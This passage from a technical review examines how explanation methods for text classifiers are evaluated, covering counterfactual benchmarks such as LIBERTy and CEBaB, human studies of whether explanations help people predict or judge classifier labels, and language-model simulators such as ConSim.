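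Toker and colleagues also ranked attributes by their average effect over a whole dataset, a test that included ConceptSHAP. Matching again did best, but it still made mistakes. When GPT-4o graded the job applicants, the three attributes with the largest effects were work experience, education and race. The best matching method listed age instead of race, and the list based on Gemini's edits had socioeconomic status instead, so an auditor who relied on either list would have missed race.

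The pairs can also be used to measure a model's sensitivity without any explanation method. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o reacts less to demographic attributes than the trained models do, and suggest that its developers trained it to do so. This holds for the job applications, where changing race moved GPT-4o's probabilities by a total of 0.42 and DeBERTa's by 0.72. But in the nurse interviews, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race (0.72) than any of the other four models.

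### What an edit should hold fixed

A common objection to edited texts is that an edit may change more than one attribute. "A waiter came at once" removes a complaint but also adds praise. A language model that rewrites a review to describe better service may also make the whole text more cheerful. CEBaB compares only texts whose labels differ on only one of the four attributes, but those labels don't cover tone, length or price.

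Toker and colleagues reply that some of the additional changes are part of the effect. If being a woman makes a nurse more likely to work in intensive care, a text that changes the nurse's gender but keeps the psychiatric department isn't what the process would have produced. In their view, language models did well on CEBaB because they make as few changes as possible, as human editors do, so the benchmark rewarded them for imitating people. The T5 result supports this, since the best method on CEBaB had learned from human edits.

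LIBERTy's scores, however, use the total effect of gender, including its effect through the department. An auditor who wants to know whether the classifier itself reacts to gender needs the direct effect, with the department held fixed. A weight in an attribute surrogate is closer to the direct effect, because it describes a change in one score while the others stay the same. A method could therefore estimate direct effects perfectly and still have a high error on LIBERTy. LIBERTy's causal models would allow a separate test of direct effects.

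The paper's comparison of prompts also weakens the claim that edits fail because they leave out indirect changes. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts for Gemini on the job applications. They describe the one that lets dependent attributes change as the best and use it in the main comparison. But in their table, the prompt that holds every other attribute constant did better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54. The differences are too small to put edits ahead of the best matching methods.

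LIBERTy's texts can also change in ways that the equations don't require. In one printed example, the male nurse is named James, while the female nurse has no name and her first answer is rewritten. Toker and colleagues count GPT-4o's wording as part of the process, which makes the measured effects exact by definition. But a classifier that reacts to names will appear to react to gender.

GPT-4o also sometimes fails to express an attribute. Human annotators found 94 per cent of the intended values in the texts overall, but only 85 per cent in the job applications. If a statement doesn't convey the applicant's new race, an unchanged grade isn't evidence that the classifier ignores race.

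## Testing whether people understand the explanations

An explanation can describe a classifier accurately and still be useless to the reader. Researchers have used four kinds of task to test explanations on people, and each kind has a different standard for a correct answer.

| Task | What participants do | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Say how good an explanation seems | Nothing, since it is an opinion |
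| Choosing | Pick the better of two classifiers | The one that is more accurate on new data |
| Predicting | Guess which label the classifier will give | The classifier's label, even if it is wrong |
| Deciding | Label the text themselves, with the explanation's help | The true label |

People can rate an explanation highly and still predict the classifier's labels wrongly. If the invented classifier reacts mainly to "hour", most people would give "poor food, slow service" a high rating as an explanation of the soup review, then wrongly expect a happy review of a long lunch to be labeled "positive". The explanation "because it contains the word 'hour'" would get a low rating but lead to the right prediction.

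Choosing the better of two classifiers can be easier than predicting a classifier's output, because a single absurd word in an explanation may show which classifier is worse without showing how it treats other texts. Predicting the output also differs from deciding whether it is correct, since a moderator who can predict that the classifier will call a comment toxic still has to judge whether it is toxic.

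### Choosing the better classifier

After testing with simulated users, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between two versions of their "Christianity" and "Atheism" classifier. The original relied on words such as "Posting", and the other was trained on posts with many of those words removed. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0 per cent against 88.6) but less accurate on a new set of web pages about religion (57.3 against 69.0).

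Participants saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six documents, with up to six words in each explanation. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method, and the researchers picked the documents either at random or to cover as many important words as possible. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants. People were good at finding the better classifier in all four, and did best with LIME and the selected documents. They also did better than someone relying on held-out accuracy. But every group saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations added to reading the documents.

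Ribeiro and colleagues also had crowdworkers improve the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten people marked words in the first round, which produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, and five more worked on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the final round. Average accuracy on the religion pages rose, although the workers knew nothing about machine learning and had never seen those pages. The three rounds took about 11 minutes of work per classifier.

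For a third experiment, on images, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Ten students trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This rise is stronger evidence than the drop in trust, since an explanation that made people distrust every classifier would also have reduced trust in this one.

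*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) found the choice between two models much harder. Participants saw the words highlighted for two networks that classified Amazon product reviews, one well trained (F1 score 0.90) and one that had stopped training too early (0.81), and had to say which network's words were more reasonable. None of the nine explanation methods did significantly better than highlighting random words, and participants hardly agreed with one another.

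The results probably differ because the bad classifiers failed in different ways. "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, so anyone can see that a classifier shouldn't rely on it. A half-trained network may use much the same words as a good one but weigh them badly, which people can't see from a list of highlighted words.

The way explanations were displayed also influenced participants' choices. When two explanations were of similar quality, participants preferred the one with more highlighted text. Some said they penalised highlights that cut awkwardly across the wording. The study of right-to-left languages mentioned in the first section concerns a related problem, since readers can't use even correct weights if they can't match them to the words.

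### Guessing a label from its own explanation

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave participants two other tasks. In one, people saw only three highlighted fragments of a text and guessed its label, and a guess counted as right if it matched the classifier's. In the other, they guessed the true label of a text the classifier was unsure about. A right answer scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if hesitant, and a wrong answer scored −1 or −0.5. The study had 367 participants for the product reviews and 121 for abstracts of scientific papers, which the classifier sorted into computer science, mathematics and physics. The classifier had mislabelled half the texts in each task.

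| Average score | LIME, reviews | Random words, reviews | LIME, abstracts | Random words, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better classifier | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Guess the classifier's label from fragments | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Guess the true label of an uncertain text | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

LIME was the best of the nine methods at conveying the classifier's label but nearly useless for the other two tasks. It also scored 0.64 on texts that the classifier had confidently mislabelled, so its explanations made wrong labels look almost as convincing as correct ones. This could help a developer find out what misled the classifier, but it could harm someone who takes the explanation as evidence that the label is correct.

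The high scores don't show that people understood the classifier. Suppose a classifier labels "The soup was cold but the waiter was lovely" negative, and the explanation highlights "cold". A reader can infer the label from the highlighted word without learning how the classifier would label another review.

### Predicting the output on new texts

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed a stricter test of simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen explanations can predict the classifier's outputs on new texts. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, giving 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The text classifier, a pre-BERT network, labelled sentences from film reviews positive or negative with 81 per cent accuracy.

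In a test called forward simulation, participants studied 16 sentences with their true labels and the classifier's labels, then predicted the classifier's labels for 16 or 32 new sentences. They then studied the same 16 sentences with explanations and predicted the classifier's labels for the same new sentences again. The new sentences never came with explanations, so highlighted words couldn't reveal the classifier's labels.

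A participant might also predict the classifier's labels well by ignoring the classifier and judging the review themselves. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time and a person 95 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 86 per cent of two-label texts ($0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=0.86$). Hase and Bansal therefore chose test sentences so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which meant that someone who always guessed the true label would match the classifier only half the time.

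In counterfactual simulation, participants saw a sentence, its true label, the classifier's label and a changed version of the sentence, then predicted how the classifier would label the changed version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction.

The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations, with the two tests combined. Before seeing explanations, they were right 62.7 per cent of the time on text and 70.7 per cent on tabular personal data, which the classifier used to predict whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars.

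| Explanation | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Most similar training example (Prototype) | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Steps to a text with the other label | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on tables was statistically significant ($p=0.014$). On text, the 95 per cent confidence interval for LIME is about −9 to +11 points, so a useful gain remains possible. This interval also overlaps with the one for tables (2 to 20), so concluding that LIME works for tables but not for text is risky.

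When Hase and Bansal split the results by type of test instead, Prototype improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points ($p=0.032$). This is weak evidence, because the two breakdowns contain 20 comparisons, and about one would have $p<0.05$ by chance if no method had any effect. Participants also saw the same material twice, which might have improved their answers even without explanations.

In one example where explanations helped, the classifier labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive, and the changed version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which were still there, and negative weight to "sucks", which had been replaced by a similar word. This suggested, correctly, that the label would stay the same. Among participants with LIME or Prototype explanations, correct answers rose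 from three out of six to five out of six.

The other sentence was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", also labelled positive. The changed version was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which the classifier labelled negative. LIME's surrogate had a constant of 0.91 and five words with weights below 0.04, so it gave no sign that changing three of those words would reverse the label. The anchor was "bittersweet", which doesn't apply to a sentence without that word. Only seven of 13 answers were right across all the methods.

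Hase and Bansal acknowledge that their changed sentences, which include phrases such as "vibrant with devoid events", are often unrealistic, but they want to assess all of a classifier's possible behaviour. Someone who only needs to predict a classifier's labels for real reviews might find the explanations more or less useful than this test suggests.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system made its prediction. LIME got the highest average rating for text (4.78), though it had barely improved participants' own predictions. In the counterfactual test, an increase in a text explanation's rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The study therefore found no evidence that people can tell which explanations will help them.

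More examples didn't solve the problem. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), crowdworkers read 40 film reviews with explanations and predicted the classifier's labels for 20 more without them. The explanations came from LIME, from the network's attention weights (which set how much each word draws on the others), or from random selection. None of them clearly helped people predict the labels. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites such negative results as a reason to redesign user studies, since people may not be able to learn how a classifier behaves from a few examples.

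### Making a better decision

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used texts that a classifier was uncertain about to test whether explanations help people correct it. Participants saw the predicted label, the probabilities, three fragments supporting the prediction and three opposing it, but not the text itself. With LIME, they scored 0.50 when the classifier was right and −0.45 when it was wrong. With random words, they scored 0.53 and −0.43. Participants seem to have mostly followed the predicted label, regardless of which fragments they saw.

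The best average score on the abstracts was only 0.17. It came from showing participants phrases of two to four words selected by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a label's score back through the network to the words. In one case, the classifier gave physics a probability of 0.48 and computer science 0.07. The phrases listed as evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients". A participant recognised this as computer science and confidently chose the right label. The explanation helped because the evidence for physics was obviously bad. LIME tends to find convincing evidence on both sides, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think leaves people undecided.

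Any explanation, even an empty one, may change how people behave. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) therefore included a placebo explanation as a control in a large experiment, reported in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. Explanations that score the input's features, as LIME and SHAP do, improved people's decisions only marginally and sometimes made them worse. The paper concerns such explanations in general, so its result may not apply exactly to highlighted text.

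### Phrases, topics and sentences compared with words

Several studies have compared explanations made of words with explanations made of larger or more abstract units. In the simplest comparison, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran LRP with both words and phrases. When participants guessed the classifier's label for the abstracts, they scored 0.26 with words and 0.44 with phrases. But they also scored higher with random phrases than with random words (0.29 against 0.07), so much of the gain may come from showing people more of the text.

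SelfExplain combines phrases from the text with phrases from the training data. Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021), in *SELFEXPLAIN*, add two parts to a classifier such as RoBERTa and train the whole network together. One part splits the sentence into grammatical phrases and estimates how much each supports the predicted label:

$$r_j = p(x) - s_j$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of that label for the whole sentence, and $s_j$ is a trained layer's estimate of the probability without phrase $j$. The other part searches the training data for the phrases whose vectors are most similar to the sentence's. For a review that praises a restaurant's soup, the explanation might include "the good soup" from the review and "great food" from the training data. The additions didn't reduce accuracy. On film-review sentences, RoBERTa scored 94.8 per cent without them and 95.1 per cent with them.

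Fourteen graduate students in computer science compared SelfExplain with two existing methods on 50 sentences. One method highlights words by the slope of the output, and the other finds influential training examples. The students rated SelfExplain's explanations as better justifications of the label (a gain of 32 per cent) and easier to understand (29 per cent more than the best alternative). They also said the explanations made them trust the predictions more. All of these results are ratings, and the students could see both the predicted and true labels.

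Rajagopal and colleagues also ran a prediction test, in which explanations improved people's guesses of the classifier's output by an average of 22 per cent. The test used only three judges and 16 sentences, which gave 48 answers with explanations and 48 without. It compared having an explanation with having none, so it can't show that phrases work better than words.

The judges also saw the explanations alongside the sentences they had to label, and SelfExplain's phrases reveal a lot about the label. A separate BERT classifier given only the phrases from the training data was right 93 per cent of the time, while one given the full sentences was right 90 per cent of the time. For a negative review about an incomprehensible story, the phrases were "empty theatres" and "tumble weed". A reader could easily guess "negative" from these, but wouldn't learn that the story was the problem.

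*Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, He and Gui, 2022) presents HINT, a network that explains a review through topics. It groups the sentences by topic and shows each topic as a word cloud, coloured to show whether the topic is positive or negative. For one film review, it displayed a large negative topic about the acting and script and a positive one about the soundtrack. This is close to an attribute explanation, but readers have to name the topics themselves.

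Three evaluators with degrees in computer science scored explanations of 100 texts on a scale of 1 to 5. HINT averaged 4.37 for correctness, meant to reflect how easily the evaluators could infer the label from the explanation. VMASK, which highlights words, averaged 4.13, and a network that highlights words and sentences averaged 3.89. The evaluators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The study had no condition without explanations, and Yan and colleagues report only scores, not the share of labels the evaluators guessed correctly. HINT also scored highest on "faithfulness", but ratings of this kind measure how plausible an explanation seems.

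*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) measured people's decisions. Crowdworkers judged whether film reviews were positive and whether Wikipedia articles were promotional. They were randomly assigned to see texts with no highlights, with important words highlighted, or with important sentences highlighted. The highlights came from SHAP and a BERT classifier, and covered about 10 per cent of each text. An answer counted as correct if it matched the true label, not the classifier's. Zafar and colleagues argue that the two labels rarely differed because the classifiers made almost no mistakes.

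| Highlights | Film reviews, correct | Wikipedia, correct | Wikipedia, average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% | 2,292 |
| Words | 80% | 61% | 3,134 |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 2,047 |

On film reviews, people did best without any explanation. Highlighted words lowered their scores by seven points, and highlighted sentences lowered them by less. The difference among the three conditions was significant ($p=0.001$). On Wikipedia articles, which were harder to judge, people who saw highlighted sentences were the most accurate and the fastest.

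The paper calls sentence explanations significantly more effective than word explanations, but its own tests don't support this for accuracy. The $p$-values for words against sentences were 0.03 on film reviews and 0.10 on Wikipedia articles, both above the threshold of 0.017 that the paper set for comparing two conditions, to allow for multiple comparisons. It also reports that sentences increased the information people provided per second by more than 150 per cent on Wikipedia. That figure compares averages of 0.0018 and 0.0007 bits per second, with standard deviations of 0.0017 and 0.0012, so it is very uncertain.

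There is more direct evidence that HI-Concept, described earlier, helps people predict a classifier's labels. Participants guessed the labels correctly more often with HI-Concept's explanations than without them. But the study compared two attribute methods and didn't include LIME or SHAP.

### A language model in place of participants

Human studies are expensive, and most of those above were too small to distinguish between similar methods, so some researchers replace the participants with a model. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) measures how much explanations improve a second model's predictions of the classifier's outputs. It supplies explanations even for the test texts, on the grounds that highlighted parts of the input add no information. However, the choice of what to highlight does add information, as Lertvittayakumjorn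 and Toni's participants showed when they guessed labels from three fragments.

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, apply the idea to attribute explanations and avoid this problem. They ask a language model, called the simulator, to predict what a classifier will return. The prompt has up to three parts. It first describes the task and, in some versions, lists the attributes that matter most for each label. It may then show example texts with the classifier's labels, with or without an explanation of each. Finally, it presents new texts without explanations. The score is the share of new texts for which the simulator's guess $\Psi(x)$ matches the classifier's label:

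$$\text{simulatability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\Psi(x_i)=\hat f(x_i)\big]$$

The attributes are unnamed directions in the classifier's hidden vectors. The prompt describes each one by listing the five words that activate it most and, if it can take negative values, the five that activate it least. Another method matches each direction to one of a set of labels proposed by OpenAI's o1 model, but the word lists usually worked better.

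Poché and colleagues compared five extraction methods with two baselines. One baseline gives the simulator no explanation. The other skips extraction and treats each number in the hidden vector as an attribute. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator in 24,560 settings, which differed in dataset, classifier, prompt and other choices, and cost about seven dollars in total.

Scores from different settings aren't comparable, so the researchers treated each setting as a vote. One method beats another if it scores higher in at least half of the settings they share, with ties counting as half a win. The researchers ranked the methods by how many others they beat, and rank 1 is best in the table below. "Biographies" means guessing a person's occupation from a short biography, and "tweets" means recognising emotions.

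| Method | Overall | Biographies | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Independent component analysis | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Single numbers in the hidden vector | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Principal component analysis | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
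| Singular value decomposition | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The two lowest-ranked methods did worse overall than giving no explanation. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, principal component analysis had preserved nearly all of BERT's labels on news articles, so directions that retain almost everything the classifier needs can still mislead a reader.

On IMDB, giving no explanation ranked second. A language model can already tell a good review from a bad one, so if the classifier is accurate, the simulator can match most of its labels without the explanation. Poché and colleagues tested for this by replacing the label names with codes, such as "Class_0" for "Surgeon". Explanations clearly helped with the codes but made no clear difference with the real names, where they suspect GPT-4o-mini took a shortcut and didn't use the attributes.

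Even that gain is ambiguous. If the prompt contains no labelled examples, a simulator without explanations cannot know what "Class_0" means. A list of words such as "surgery" and "hospital" would reveal that it stands for surgeons, which would improve the score even if the list gave no information about the classifier's idiosyncrasies. The comparison is fairer when prompts already include examples with the classifier's coded labels, because the simulator can infer what the codes mean. It would also help to adopt Hase and Bansal's solution of testing on a set in which the classifier gets at least half the texts wrong.

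The ranking combines settings with real names and settings with codes, so part of it comes from prompts in which the simulator may have ignored the explanations. It also doesn't reflect the size of the differences, since a method that wins 51 per cent of its comparisons with a rival gets the same credit as one that wins them all. The most stable result is that matrix factorisation, sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis generally did better than principal component analysis and singular value decomposition. Two other simulators, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, gave similar rankings on a smaller set of experiments.

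Matrix factorisation's first place is less secure. The method requires hidden vectors without negative numbers, so the researchers could use it on only two of the five classifiers, both of which they had modified for this purpose. The single hidden numbers ranked above it on one of these. Two of the researchers had also helped develop COCKATIEL, which uses matrix factorisation. The researchers note that their sparse autoencoder lacked recent improvements.

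Poché and colleagues say there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking. A language model can use every line of a 2,000-token prompt when it answers, whereas some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from 16 sentences. *Evaluating Explanations* gives a small reason for caution from its results on word explanations. Attention was among the best methods on its automatic test and LIME did poorly, but neither definitely helped crowdworkers predict the classifier's labels.
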